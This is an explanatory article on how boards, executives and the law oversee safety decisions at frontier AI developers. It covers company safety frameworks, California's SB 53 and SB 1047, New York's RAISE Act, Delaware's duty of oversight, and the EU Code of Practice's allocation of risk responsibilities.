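# Board and executive oversight of AI safety at frontier developers: company practice and legal requirements

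## The people and bodies that oversee safety at an AI developer

Board and executive oversight of AI safety is the set of arrangements that make an AI company's directors and senior managers accountable for the dangers of the models it builds. These arrangements determine how much testing a model needs, whether its safeguards are good enough, and who may release it or stop a release. Some come from statute, and the companies designed most of the rest themselves.

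Frontier developers train the most capable general-purpose AI models. In December 2026 the strongest publicly available models come from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, whose AI laboratory is Google DeepMind. Meta, Amazon, Microsoft and xAI (now part of SpaceX) also train large models, as do Mistral in France and Moonshot, Alibaba and Zhipu in China. California's SB 53, reproduced in the legal database AGORA as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier developer more precisely, as a company that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. It becomes a large frontier developer if it and its affiliates took in more than $500 million in the previous year.

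### Boards and executives

A board of directors legally directs a company, but most directors have other jobs and meet only a few times a year. Executives run the company day to day, with the heads of research, security, legal affairs and other areas working under the chief executive. To control the company, the board appoints the chief executive, can dismiss that person, and approves important policies. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), for example, the chief executive and a designated safety officer propose changes to the policy, and the board approves them. A board can also demand information and reserve certain decisions for itself, so that managers may not go ahead without its vote.

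Dismissing the chief executive is the most drastic of these powers. OpenAI's board had the legal power to fire Sam Altman, the chief executive, in November 2023, but it could not make the dismissal last. According to Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, Altman returned a week later, and Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist who had voted for the dismissal, eventually left the company. *Novel Corporate Governance Structures* (Fan and Nguyen, 2025) adds that the board was reconfigured and that Altman later rejoined it.

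Directors and officers owe fiduciary duties of care and loyalty to the company or charity they serve. A director may breach the duty of care by voting for a release without asking to see any test results, or the duty of loyalty by pressing for the release to benefit a personal investment. American courts have also developed a duty of oversight, which Gadinis (2026), in lecture slides on corporate law and AI, says "requires attention without specifying conclusions". A board that carefully studies the evidence on a dangerous model and then approves the model may well have met this duty.

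In an ordinary corporation, those duties are owed to the company and its stockholders. A public benefit corporation (PBC) is a for-profit company whose directors must balance stockholders' returns against a stated public benefit and the interests of the people affected by its conduct. Its directors could hold back a lucrative model for the public's sake without having to show that doing so would be profitable in the long run. OpenAI's business became a PBC in October 2025, under the control of a nonprofit, and Anthropic is also one. Google DeepMind belongs to Alphabet, an ordinary corporation, so Gadinis overstates slightly in saying that the leading laboratories have all gravitated to the PBC form.

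Commentators dispute how much the public benefit corporation (PBC) form adds. Weiss (2026), in the *Arizona State Law Journal*, argues that managers of traditional corporations can already largely put the public interest first, and that unusual structures may drive away the capital and talent that responsible development needs. Andrew Muchin Goldblatt, in an abstract on LexBlog, argues that Delaware wrote its PBC statute for businesses that wanted to add a public purpose, while OpenAI was a mission-driven body moving in the opposite direction. Goldblatt says the resulting structure "generates real friction but fires on the wrong triggers". Both critics would agree that a company's PBC status is a poor guide to how its directors will handle a risky model.

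An independent director does not work for the company and has no business or family tie to it that could sway their judgement. A university professor with no stake in the company would normally qualify. Altman has a seat on OpenAI's board but is not independent, because he runs the company.

These people mostly argue over the safety framework, a developer's published policy on which capabilities it treats as dangerous, how it tests for them and what it does when it finds them. Anthropic's framework, for example, requires stronger safeguards against misuse and theft for models that could significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make chemical or biological weapons. Companies began publishing frameworks in September 2023. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI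 models, covers twelve of them. All twelve address accountability, but only nine set conditions for halting deployment and eight for halting development. Six other companies, including Mistral and Zhipu, had signed an international pledge to write a framework but had not yet published one, according to a December 2025 copy of METR's list, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*.

An internal audit team checks whether the company follows its framework, and reports to the board instead of to the managers whose work it checks. For example, it might check whether the required tests for every model released in a year were finished before the launch date. Microsoft places its framework under "independent internal audit and board oversight", as quoted by METR. This commits the company to little until the auditors choose what to examine.

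### The chain of oversight

Evidence about a model passes in steps from the people who test it to the people who can replace the company's leaders. Every developer arranges these steps differently, so the table shows a composite.

| Link | What it receives | What it decides |
|---|---|---|
| Research team | The model, and the framework's thresholds | Which tests to run and how to read the results |
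| Internal review group | Test results and an account of the safeguards | Whether to recommend release, more testing or stronger safeguards |
| Accountable executive | The recommendation, with any dissent | Whether to release, delay or stop |
| Board committee | Briefings on major releases and on serious incidents | Whether to accept the executive's decision, where it has the power to refuse |
| Full board | Reports from the committee and from executives | Who runs the company, what the framework requires, and any matter reserved for directors |
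| Whoever elects the board | The directors' record | Who sits on the board |

OpenAI fits this pattern fairly closely. Its internal review group is the Safety Advisory Group, which OpenAI (2025) describes as a cross-functional body that evaluates risk levels and safeguards and makes recommendations to leadership, which then decides. Above both is the Safety and Security Committee of the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation's board, which can halt a release.

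Anthropic's board comes in later and usually has a smaller role. Ordinarily, staff experts assess the risks and draft a Risk Report, and colleagues look for weaknesses in it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer (Anthropic's designated safety officer) then make what the company calls "the ultimate determination" on whether the assessment is adequate and what to do about development and deployment. The directors and the trustees of the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects a majority of the board, receive the decision, the report and the internal criticism only after that.

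As an exception, the board and the trust must both approve the report when a major part of the case for going ahead is that other companies' models pose a danger anyway, so one more model adds little. This requirement seems sensible because executives under commercial pressure have strong reasons to find that argument convincing.

Other developers have shorter chains of oversight, or give the final decision to different people. In the frameworks that METR compared, Amazon's senior leadership makes the go/no-go decision, Cohere's chief executive delegates it to the chief scientist, and the Korean company Naver leaves final decisions on serious risks to its board or the risk management committee. Despite its name, the "Frontier AI Governance Board" at G42, a technology company in Abu Dhabi, is an internal review group in the table's terms. Its members are four company officers, including the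 general counsel.

The people and bodies that oversee safety at an AI developer depend on the research team that tests its models. In August 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) relayed a *Financial Times* report that OpenAI had disbanded the team that assessed catastrophic risks from its models. OpenAI disputes this and says that the team remains. If a company dissolves its testing team, every committee above it may keep its formal powers but have much less evidence to act on.

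In an ordinary company, stockholders elect the directors. OpenAI has moved much of that power from investors to its Foundation, and Anthropic has moved much of it to its trust. The theory is that directors can more easily refuse a profitable release if investors do not control their seats.

### Law, undertaking and promise

The term "governance requirement" can mean a legal duty, a binding undertaking to a public authority or a company's own promise. In practice, these differ in who can act when the company breaks them.

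Legal duties bind a company whether or not it agrees to them. SB 53, for example, requires a large frontier developer to publish a safety framework and comply with it. Only California's attorney general can sue over a breach, for up to $1 million per violation. An analysis for the California State Assembly called the bill's approach "very light-touch". Fiduciary duties are also legal duties, but normally stockholders enforce them by suing on the company's behalf. An outsider harmed by a model would need another legal basis for a claim.

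A binding undertaking is a commitment that a company gives to a public authority, usually because the authority could otherwise block its plans. When OpenAI restructured in 2025, it accepted terms from the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities in their states. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group that monitors the restructuring, reports that the company must consider only its mission in safety and security decisions. The two attorneys general can enforce such terms, while OpenAI's employees, its customers and the campaign group can only urge them to do so.

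No outside body enforces a company's own promises, though staff, customers and the press can complain if it breaks them. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* recounts that Anthropic's first framework committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. In February 2026 Anthropic replaced that framework with one that no longer promises to meet its full safety standard regardless of what competitors do. The company still commits to delay in some circumstances, chiefly when it has clear evidence of a significant lead. Anthropic decided for itself to change its promise, though its reason is a serious one: if a careful developer stops and the rest carry on, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace.

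SB 53 blurs this division by letting California's attorney general enforce a company's statements about its own conduct. Developers have responded by choosing which of their statements the law covers. Anthropic calls its Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary and addresses the statute in separate compliance documents. OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* in May 2026 to serve as its framework under the law. It also maintains its older and better-known Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI (2026) describes as including practices that go beyond legal requirements.

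California may therefore be unable to enforce a strict commitment in one of the well-known policies. The attorney general might argue that the statutory definition, "documented technical and organizational protocols" for catastrophic risk, is broad enough to cover both kinds of document. AGORA's text of the statute also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. This prohibition applies wherever the statement appears, so a company that is free to drop a voluntary safeguard could still violate the statute by pretending to have kept it.

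### Why safety decisions strain ordinary governance

*Corporate governance for frontier AI labs*, a research agenda, describes the purpose of corporate governance as adding structure, introducing independent challenge and holding decisions to account. Companies have long done this for accounts, pay and mergers. It works as well as it does partly because voting shareholders lose money when directors make mistakes.

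Most of the loss from a frontier AI accident could fall on people who have no vote in the company and may never have used its products. Stockholders can lose only what they invested. SB 53 limits the term "catastrophic risk" to dangers that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident.

The evidence is also hard for a part-time director to judge. A board that reviews a company's accounts can rely on settled accounting rules and an established audit profession. In OpenAI's framework, by contrast, some tests can help rule out a dangerous capability, but a high score on them does not establish that the model has it. The company treats any single measurement as a lower bound, because better tools and techniques may later reveal more capability in the same model. It then makes a "holistic judgment" on all the evidence.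 A director without technical training is very unlikely to be able to redo that judgement, and the people best placed to explain it work for the executives whose decision the board is supposed to check. Outside help is also limited. Anthropic plans to have external experts review its Risk Reports, but concedes that no well-established organisations or procedures exist for such reviews.

Safety work also costs money. While a release is delayed, the developer earns nothing from the new model and competitors go on selling theirs. Safeguards add expenses even after release. OpenAI began to rewrite its safety rules in August 2026, after a breach involving Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) puts the computing overhead of the company's new monitoring at about 20%. Executives see such costs at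 once, but the losses avoided by preventing an accident don't appear in the accounts.

A contributor to Lawfare, writing after Altman's return to OpenAI, concluded that the people in charge of safety need insulation from the profit motive and the ordinary company hierarchy, modeled on the protections for independent agencies in the US government. It is hard to know how much insulation would be enough. In 2023, OpenAI's board already answered to a charitable mission instead of to investors, yet its decision to remove Altman was reversed within a week.

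## What United States law requires of boards and executives

American lawmakers require AI developers to describe how they oversee safety, but mostly let them decide how to organize that oversight. Neither California's SB 53 nor New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act requires a developer to have a safety committee, a designated executive or an officer's signature on a statement of compliance. Legislators in both states had earlier voted for stricter duties. Corporate law also requires directors to monitor the central risks of their business. This older duty applies to the board more directly than either AI statute does, but only stockholders can enforce it, and their lawsuits usually fail.

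### What legislators voted for and what became law

In August 2024, California's legislature passed the strictest of these texts, the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), or SB 1047. It mainly covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and over $100 million of computing power to train. Before training one, a developer would have had to write a safety and security protocol and designate senior personnel to ensure that staff and contractors followed it.

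SB 1047 would also have required the chief technology officer, or someone more senior, to sign an annual statement of compliance for the attorney general, the first within 30 days of a model's release. The officer would have had to describe the materials and tests behind the statement and assess the risk that the company's protocol would not be enough to prevent serious harm. An executive who had read nothing before signing would have had to say so or mislead the attorney general. Since 2002, federal law has similarly required the chief executives and finance chiefs of listed companies to certify their financial reports.

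From 2026, SB 1047 would have required an outside auditor to check developers' compliance each year, including whether the designated people had enough power to do their job. It would also have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a chemical weapon. But even this bill would have placed few requirements on company boards. (The "Board of Frontier Models" it would have created was a state body.) Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, objecting that it singled out large and expensive models regardless of how risky their uses were.

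Newsom signed SB 53 a year later. New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and a heavily amended version in March 2026.

| Provision | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | SB 53 (as enacted) | RAISE Act (signed December 2025) | RAISE Act (amended March 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Designated senior personnel | Yes | No | Yes | No, only contacts for the regulator |
| Officer's signature on a compliance statement | Yes, chief technology officer or above | No | No | No |
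| Description of internal governance | No separate duty, but the protocol had to explain how the developer would meet its obligations | Yes | No separate duty | Yes, "in detail" |
| Third-party audit | Yes, every year | No | No | No |
| Ban on unsafe deployment | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes, including contractors and advisers | Yes, for employees who work on serious safety risks | No | No |
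| Yearly review | Yes, of the protocol and safeguards | Yes, of the framework | Yes, of the protocol | Yes, of the framework |
| Maximum penalty | 10% of the model's computing cost, then 30%, for violations that cause harm or an imminent threat | $1 million per violation | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

SB 53 has smaller penalties, as well as lighter duties, than SB 1047 proposed. Under SB 1047, a developer that spent $1 billion on computing for a model could have faced up to $100 million for a first harmful violation and $300 million for a later one. SB 53 caps the penalty at $1 million, which is less than 0.2% of the yearly revenue of the smallest company subject to it. A fine of that size is unlikely to change a release decision on its own, although a public lawsuit by the attorney general might.

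### How New York arrived at California's wording

New York's bill at first closely resembled SB 1047, California's vetoed bill. In March 2025 Senator Andrew Gounardes introduced the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), which would have required an annual independent audit and protected whistleblowers. The auditor would have assessed whether the developer's senior compliance personnel had real authority, a requirement worded almost the same as in SB 1047.

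Lawmakers removed the audit and whistleblower provisions before they passed the bill. The New York State Senate's amended print of the *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), which Hochul signed in December 2025, still required a developer to designate senior personnel responsible for compliance. The definition of a safety and security protocol included this requirement, so a document that put nobody in charge would not have counted as one. The bill also kept the ban on unsafe deployment.

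Neither lasted. New York's governor often signs a bill on the understanding that the legislature will soon amend it. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that lawmakers introduced the agreed changes a day before the 2026 session opened, replacing much of the text with language from California's law. Governor Hochul signed the changes on 27 March, according to BillSponsor's *New York Senate Bill 8828* (2026). The December text was due to take effect ninety days after she signed it, so the duty to designate senior personnel bound developers for a few days at most.

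New York lawmakers had already given up the audit in 2025, so its loss was not due to California's wording. That wording did lead New York to lose the designation duty and the deployment ban, both of which California's own legislature had voted for in 2024.

The New York State Senate's amended *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* takes effect on 1 January 2027 and goes beyond SB 53 in some respects. A large frontier developer must file a disclosure statement before it develops, deploys or operates a frontier model in New York, and a privately held one must list everyone who owns 5% or more of it. Large frontier developers must also give the state three points of contact to receive the regulator's inquiries. The law doesn't make these contacts responsible for the company's compliance, so a developer could presumably name junior lawyers. The disclosures therefore may not identify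 the executive who decides whether a model is safe.

### What a duty to describe governance compels

The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025) requires a large frontier developer to write, publish and comply with a framework describing its approach to ten subjects. The ninth, which is the law's main provision on governance, is "instituting internal governance practices to ensure implementation of these processes". The law doesn't define those practices. New York's version uses the same phrase but requires the company to describe "in detail" how it handles each subject.

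A company's framework must cover governance and explain how the company reviews risk assessments and safeguards when it decides to deploy a model or use it extensively internally. California's attorney general can sue a company that omits either subject or fails to follow what its framework describes.

But the law sets no minimum structure, so a developer takes on more legal risk by writing a stricter rule into its framework. Suppose one developer's framework gives its chief executive sole power to approve releases, while another's requires a vote of independent directors. The first developer's chief executive could release a model over the objections of every safety researcher at the company without breaching that part of the framework. At the second company, a release without the directors' vote would violate the statute, even if the model turned out to be harmless.

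This gives lawyers a reason to keep the statutory document vague, and may partly explain why developers separate it from their better-known voluntary policies. A very thin description is also risky, since the attorney general could argue that one sentence about "appropriate internal oversight" does not comply. That argument seems stronger in New York, because the law there includes the words "in detail". But the argument would concern only how much the company wrote, so the company could answer it by describing weak oversight at greater length.

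The duty to review has a similar gap. SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act require a large developer to "review and, as appropriate, update" its framework at least once a year. If the company makes a material change, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, but the new version does not have to be safer. SB 1047 and the December RAISE text at least directed the yearly review towards new model capabilities and industry best practice.

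The 30 days also appear to start when the change is made, so a developer could perhaps loosen a safeguard on Monday, release a model on Tuesday and publish its reasons weeks later. It would still have to publish a transparency report with the release, and both laws prohibit materially misleading statements about compliance. The laws require regular review and public reasons, but not continuous improvement.

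### The clause that mentions directors

SB 53 mentions directors only in its whistleblower provisions. A large frontier developer must give certain employees an anonymous internal channel for reporting a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk or a violation of the act. It must give the person who made the report monthly updates on its investigation. At least once a quarter, the company must share these reports and its responses with its officers and directors, but it does not have to share them with an officer or director accused of wrongdoing in a report.

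In the chain of oversight described in section 1, nearly everything that reaches the board passes through executives, who may have reasons to soften it. Under SB 53, a safety tester who thinks management has hidden a dangerous result can report the concern through a channel that reaches the directors within about three months. A director who receives such a report will find it hard to claim later that they were not told of the problem.

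SB 53's whistleblower clause covers only employees "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". An engineer on a product team who finds a problem might not qualify, though California's general whistleblower law would still protect that engineer in some cases. SB 1047's equivalent would also have covered contractors' staff, unpaid advisers and corporate officers, and would have made the company keep the records for seven years. Under SB 53, officers and directors may also wait up to three months to see reports, which is a long time when a company releases models every few weeks.

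SB 53 does not require directors to discuss, investigate or answer the reports they receive each quarter from the anonymous channel for employees. Its $1 million penalty applies to breaches of the chapter on frameworks and incident reports, not to the separate Labor Code chapter that contains the channel. Employees can sue under the Labor Code chapter and may recover their legal fees if they win. If the company retaliates, it must prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have acted the same way without the employee's report. These rules seem more likely to protect employees' jobs than to make directors read the quarterly reports.

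Neither version of New York's RAISE Act has an equivalent requirement, but a developer that operates in both states will normally have to run the channel anyway to comply with California law.

### Delaware's duty to monitor

Delaware corporate law imposes duties on directors personally. OpenAI's business and Anthropic are both Delaware corporations, so Delaware law governs their directors' duties even though both companies are based in San Francisco. It doesn't govern the duties of directors at SpaceX, which owns xAI, because SpaceX moved its incorporation from Delaware to Texas in 2024.

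The duty takes its name from Caremark International, a health care company that paid about $250 million to resolve allegations that it had paid doctors for referring patients. In 1996 Chancellor William Allen of Delaware's Court of Chancery approved Caremark's settlement with its stockholders and wrote that directors must try in good faith to ensure that the company has a system for bringing important information to them. The Delaware Supreme Court adopted the idea in *Stone v. Ritter* in 2006 and set the present test.

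A stockholder can win by proving either of two failures:

- The directors utterly failed to set up any system of reporting or controls.
- The directors had such a system but consciously failed to monitor it, typically by ignoring warnings that lawyers call "red flags".

In both cases the directors must have acted in bad faith, which means they knew they were not doing their job. Carelessness is not enough. Bad faith is hard to prove, but the consequences for directors are more serious when it is proved. Most corporate charters excuse directors from paying damages for careless decisions, but Delaware law does not let a charter excuse bad faith.

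For two decades after the *Caremark* ruling, few claims under it survived the first stage of a lawsuit. *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) made the duty look more serious. Blue Bell Creameries, an ice cream maker, had sold products contaminated with listeria, and three people died. Its stockholders alleged that the board had no committee for food safety, no regular time to discuss it and no procedure requiring managers to report on it. Managers had received alarming test results, but the board's minutes gave no sign that directors heard about them.

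Blue Bell answered that it had followed food safety regulations and that government inspectors had visited its plants. The Delaware Supreme Court did not accept this as a substitute for board oversight and let the claim go ahead. Food safety was "mission critical" for a company that sold only ice cream, so directors had to make a good-faith effort to monitor it themselves.

The Court of Chancery applied the same reasoning to Boeing in 2021, after two crashes of its 737 MAX aircraft had killed 346 people. According to the stockholders' complaint, no board committee was responsible for aircraft safety, and managers decided when to tell directors about it. The complaint also alleged that the board treated the first crash mainly as a public relations problem. The court allowed the claim against the directors to proceed. The case settled for $237.5 million, paid by Boeing's insurers, and the company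 agreed to add a director with expertise in aviation or product safety.

In January 2023, Vice Chancellor Travis Laster held that officers, like directors, owe a duty of oversight. The case concerned David Fairhurst, a former head of human resources at McDonald's, whom stockholders accused of ignoring sexual harassment at the company. An officer's duty normally covers only that person's area of work, which for a chief executive is the whole company. A head of human resources must watch for harassment and report red flags upwards, but need not monitor food safety.

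### Why these claims usually fail

Chancellor Allen called the *Caremark* claim "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law". It is difficult partly because the plaintiff must prove that the directors acted in bad faith. A board that has set up a safety committee, receives reports and asks a few questions will usually defeat the claim, even if its questions were poor and its decision was disastrous.

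The procedure is also difficult. The claim belongs to the company, so a stockholder brings it on the company's behalf in a derivative suit. The stockholder must have owned shares at the time of the alleged failure and keep them throughout the case. The board ordinarily decides whether the company should sue. To sue without the board's approval, the stockholder must set out specific facts showing that at least half of the directors could not judge the matter fairly, for example because they face a substantial risk of liability themselves.

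The McDonald's case failed this test. In March 2023 Laster found that the directors had responded to the warnings about harassment, so they did not face a serious risk of liability. They could therefore decide whether McDonald's should sue Fairhurst, and Laster dismissed the suit. A ruling that officers owe the duty does little to help stockholders when the board has behaved reasonably well.

Stockholders also need these facts before they can question anyone under oath. They usually get them by using a right to inspect certain company records, chiefly board minutes and the papers directors received. In both *Marchand* and the Boeing case, safety was conspicuously missing from those records. Directors could respond cynically by filling the minutes with references to safety, but having safety on the agenda at every meeting would still be an improvement on Blue Bell's practice.

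Delaware courts are much more willing to enforce the duty of oversight when a company breaks the law than when its directors make bad business judgements. In 2009 the Court of Chancery dismissed a claim that Citigroup's directors should have seen the danger in subprime mortgages, because taking commercial risks is a normal part of business. Blue Bell and Boeing, by contrast, operated under detailed safety regulations.

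### Applying the duty to an AI developer

No Delaware court has decided how this duty applies to the catastrophic risks of a frontier model. *Marchand*, which concerned a company that sold only ice cream, is a fairly good analogy for a developer that sells little except access to its models. That developer's directors would struggle to argue that model safety was a side issue. The analogy is weaker for Alphabet or Amazon, where AI is one large business among several.

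Even so, a claim that the board had no system at all would probably fail against OpenAI or Anthropic, since each has a formal process for getting safety information to directors. A stockholder would more likely allege that the directors ignored red flags. Suppose a developer's testers warn the directors in three successive quarters that a safeguard against biological misuse does not work, but the directors never discuss the warnings and let the releases continue. If someone then uses the model in an attack and the company suffers heavy losses, its stockholders would have a plausible case.

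SB 53 could make such a case easier because its quarterly reports would help to prove what the directors knew. The statute also requires a large developer to comply with its own framework, so a board that knowingly lets executives ignore the framework is permitting a violation of law, which Delaware courts treat far more seriously than commercial risk-taking. The risk of such a claim may matter more to directors personally than the $1 million penalty, which falls on the company. A successful *Caremark* claim could make directors pay damages themselves, although insurance usually covers much of a settlement.

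Under the McDonald's ruling, a head of safety who sees an alarming test result and keeps quiet, perhaps to avoid delaying a launch, could breach an executive's duty to report upwards. That duty also gives the safety head a legal reason to insist on telling the chief executive and the board, which is useful when colleagues would rather keep the result quiet.

However, the duty protects the company and only indirectly the public. Any damages go to the company, and their size depends on what the company lost. The families of people killed by a model's misuse could not bring a *Caremark* claim unless they owned shares. A release that endangered many strangers but made money would give stockholders very little to sue over. Stockholders also sue after the damage is done, so the duty prevents harm only if the prospect of a court finding that they ignored a warning influences directors beforehand.

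### Enforcing a public benefit corporation's duty

The public benefit corporation (PBC) form addresses this problem only in part. Its directors must take the interests of affected people into account, but those people cannot enforce the duty. Under Delaware's statute, directors owe no duty to anyone merely because that person has an interest in the public benefit.

Only stockholders can sue over the balance that directors strike, and only if together they own at least 2% of the company's shares. In October 2025 investors valued OpenAI at about $500 billion, so 2% of its shares were worth about $10 billion. Holders of such stakes are mostly founders, large investors and business partners, who are unlikely to sue a company for being too eager to release a profitable model. If the company is listed on a stock exchange, shares worth $2 million are enough.

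Stockholders who clear the threshold then face a legal test that favours directors. Directors satisfy the duty if they were informed, had no conflict of interest and made a decision that some person of ordinary, sound judgement could approve. Almost any release would pass if the board had read the safety report first. Directors who failed the test would not normally have to pay damages unless they had a conflict of interest, but a court could still order the company to act differently.

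The balancing duty therefore mainly gives directors a legal defence if they choose to delay a model, and does little to make reluctant directors delay one. OpenAI is a partial exception, because the attorneys general of California and Delaware can enforce the terms they negotiated with it in 2025.

### Congress, Illinois and New York's rules

By December 2026, Congress had not enacted a statute on the governance of frontier developers, although *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch* (Bullis, 2026) counted dozens of AI bills in the two chambers. One of them, H.R. 9925, could become what *The FRONTIER Act Explained* (Restrepo, 2026) calls "the nation's first comprehensive framework for frontier AI oversight".

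The proposals that would most clearly affect governance rely on outsiders to check the companies. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft bill that would override state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) adds that developers including OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind would undergo audits twice a year. House Democrats rejected the draft within hours, despite Trahan's support.

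Senate negotiators have considered going further, with a September draft that would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the federal government block unsafe models and override state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). The power to block models would revive the ban that California and New York abandoned, and officials could enforce it before any harm occurred. The duty of care would fall on the company, but it could also affect directors, because a *Caremark* claim could then rest on a federal legal obligation.

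If Congress overrode SB 53 entirely (pre-emption), the quarterly reports to directors could disappear. Delaware's duty to monitor would probably survive, because it applies to every kind of company, not just AI developers. President Trump has also tried to weaken state AI laws without Congress. His December 2025 executive order told the Justice Department to challenge them in court, though such an order does not repeal a state statute.

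Illinois has enacted the audit requirement that California and New York dropped. Senate Bill 315 requires independent third parties to audit frontier developers' safety practices every year (Edinger, *Illinois’ Landmark AI Law Sets a New Standard for Oversight*, 2026). Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026 (WGLT, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*, 2026). A developer is unlikely to maintain separate safety practices for one state, so its Illinois auditors will examine much the same tests and safeguards that it describes to California.

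New York could still add requirements by regulation, a power that the Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) lists among the main differences from California. Preparations so far have been administrative. Spangler's *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* (2026) reports that the state's AI oversight office got its first full-time employee in September 2026. By mid-November the office had opened registration for large developers, and the attorney general had announced a separate unit to enforce the law, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*.

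Spangler noted that Hochul has suggested the state could also require safeguards such as an AI "kill switch". The office probably couldn't impose one by itself. The RAISE Act lets it adopt rules to implement the act and consider further reporting and publication requirements. Under that wording, it could probably require each developer to disclose which executive is responsible for safety. A rule requiring every developer to create a board safety committee or build a shutdown system would be much easier to challenge.

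### Disclosure or prescribed structures

Lawmakers had respectable reasons for requiring only disclosure. Developers differ in ownership, size and products, and nobody has shown which form of oversight works best. If California had required a board safety committee in 2025, it might have written into law an arrangement that suited one company and only slowed down another. A disclosure law lets companies try different arrangements and lets legislators compare the results. Newsom called SB 53 a blueprint for other states and spoke of "well-balanced AI policies", as quoted in the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. New York also spared developers from complying with two quite different laws when it copied SB 53.

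Model testing and auditing are also immature. An officer who certified in 2024 that a model posed no unreasonable risk would have relied on tests whose meaning researchers still disputed. A badly designed audit might be worse than none if it falsely reassured directors. People died in the Blue Bell case even though the company's board could point to inspections and regulatory compliance.

Critics reply that disclosure rules allow the least careful company to comply by describing its own low standards. Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) scored SB 53 against ten principles, including accountability and governance, and found only "partial or vague alignment". A low score against these principles is weak evidence that the missing provisions would make models safer. But the California legislature itself found in the act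 that safety would depend partly on developers "taking due care", and SB 53 imposes no general duty to do so.

The argument that practice is still immature is also stronger against some provisions than others. Auditing a model's dangers requires reliable tests and competent auditors, but a company can name a senior executive responsible for compliance without either. Most developers that publish frameworks already assign such responsibilities internally. The New York department that houses the state's AI office has required much more than this in cybersecurity for years. The banks and insurers it supervises must appoint a chief information security officer, who reports to the board in writing at least once a year. The company's highest-ranking executive must also sign a yearly statement on compliance with the rules.

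New York's original 2017 cybersecurity rules required a responsible officer and reports to the board, as well as technical safeguards such as encryption, even though cybersecurity was not a settled science at the time. For frontier AI, lawmakers could start more modestly by restoring the designation duty that both legislatures have passed once. This would cost developers very little, and investigators would at least know whom to question first after an accident.

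## What European and international rules ask of management

European rules cover more of a developer's internal organisation than either American AI statute does. The EU's AI Act requires companies to assess and reduce the dangers of their most capable models. A voluntary code that accompanies the Act sets out who in the company should manage those dangers and who should check that work. Most leading Western developers have signed the code. As of early December 2026, the European Commission, which enforces the Act, had not opened a formal investigation into any of them.

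The Act places extra duties on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning models capable enough to cause harm on a large scale. These providers must evaluate the models, assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations belongs in this class, one-tenth of the threshold in California's SB 53.

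Article 55 places these duties on the company as a whole and mentions neither directors nor executives. The organisational detail comes from the Safety and Security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*. Samwald, Bengio and other independent experts drafted the chapter for the Commission in 2025. It contains ten commitments, and Commitment 8 covers who is responsible for systemic risk.

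### Four responsibilities

Commitment 8 has three parts, which the Code calls measures. Measure 8.1 requires signatories to define four responsibilities and allocate them across the organisation.

| Responsibility | The work | Who should hold it | The Code's examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oversight | Overseeing how the company assesses and mitigates systemic risk | A committee of the board, or one or more other suitable independent bodies | Risk committee, audit committee, council |
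| Ownership | Managing the risks and the response to serious incidents | Executives who also run the activities that create the risks | Head of Research, Head of Product |
| Support and monitoring | Helping the owners, monitoring their processes and conducting risk assessments | At least one executive who does not run those activities | Chief Risk Officer; Vice President, Safety & Security Framework |
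| Assurance | Giving the board or independent body assurance that the processes are adequate | A relevant party, supported by internal audit or an equivalent | Chief Audit Executive, Head of Internal Audit, a sub-committee |

The Code's term for the board in its oversight role is "the management body in its supervisory function". EU banking law uses the same phrase because some European companies have two boards, one to manage and one to supervise. In an American company with a single board, the phrase means the directors when they oversee the executives.

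Only the first two columns of the table are mandatory for signatories. The third column sets out a safe harbour. A company that meets those conditions, as appropriate to its risks, is presumed under the Code to have fulfilled Measure 8.1. The posts in the last column are examples, so a signatory doesn't need a chief risk officer, but it must assign the supporting and monitoring work to someone. If it gave that work to its head of product, it would lose the presumption and have to persuade the Commission that the arrangement suited its structure.

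Internal audit has a similar status. The main text of the measure mentions internal auditors only "if available", so a signatory without any could still comply, but to benefit from the presumption it would need an audit function or something equivalent.

In a small company, one director may take on the oversight that a larger company gives to a committee, and the board may provide assurance by periodically assessing the risk processes itself.

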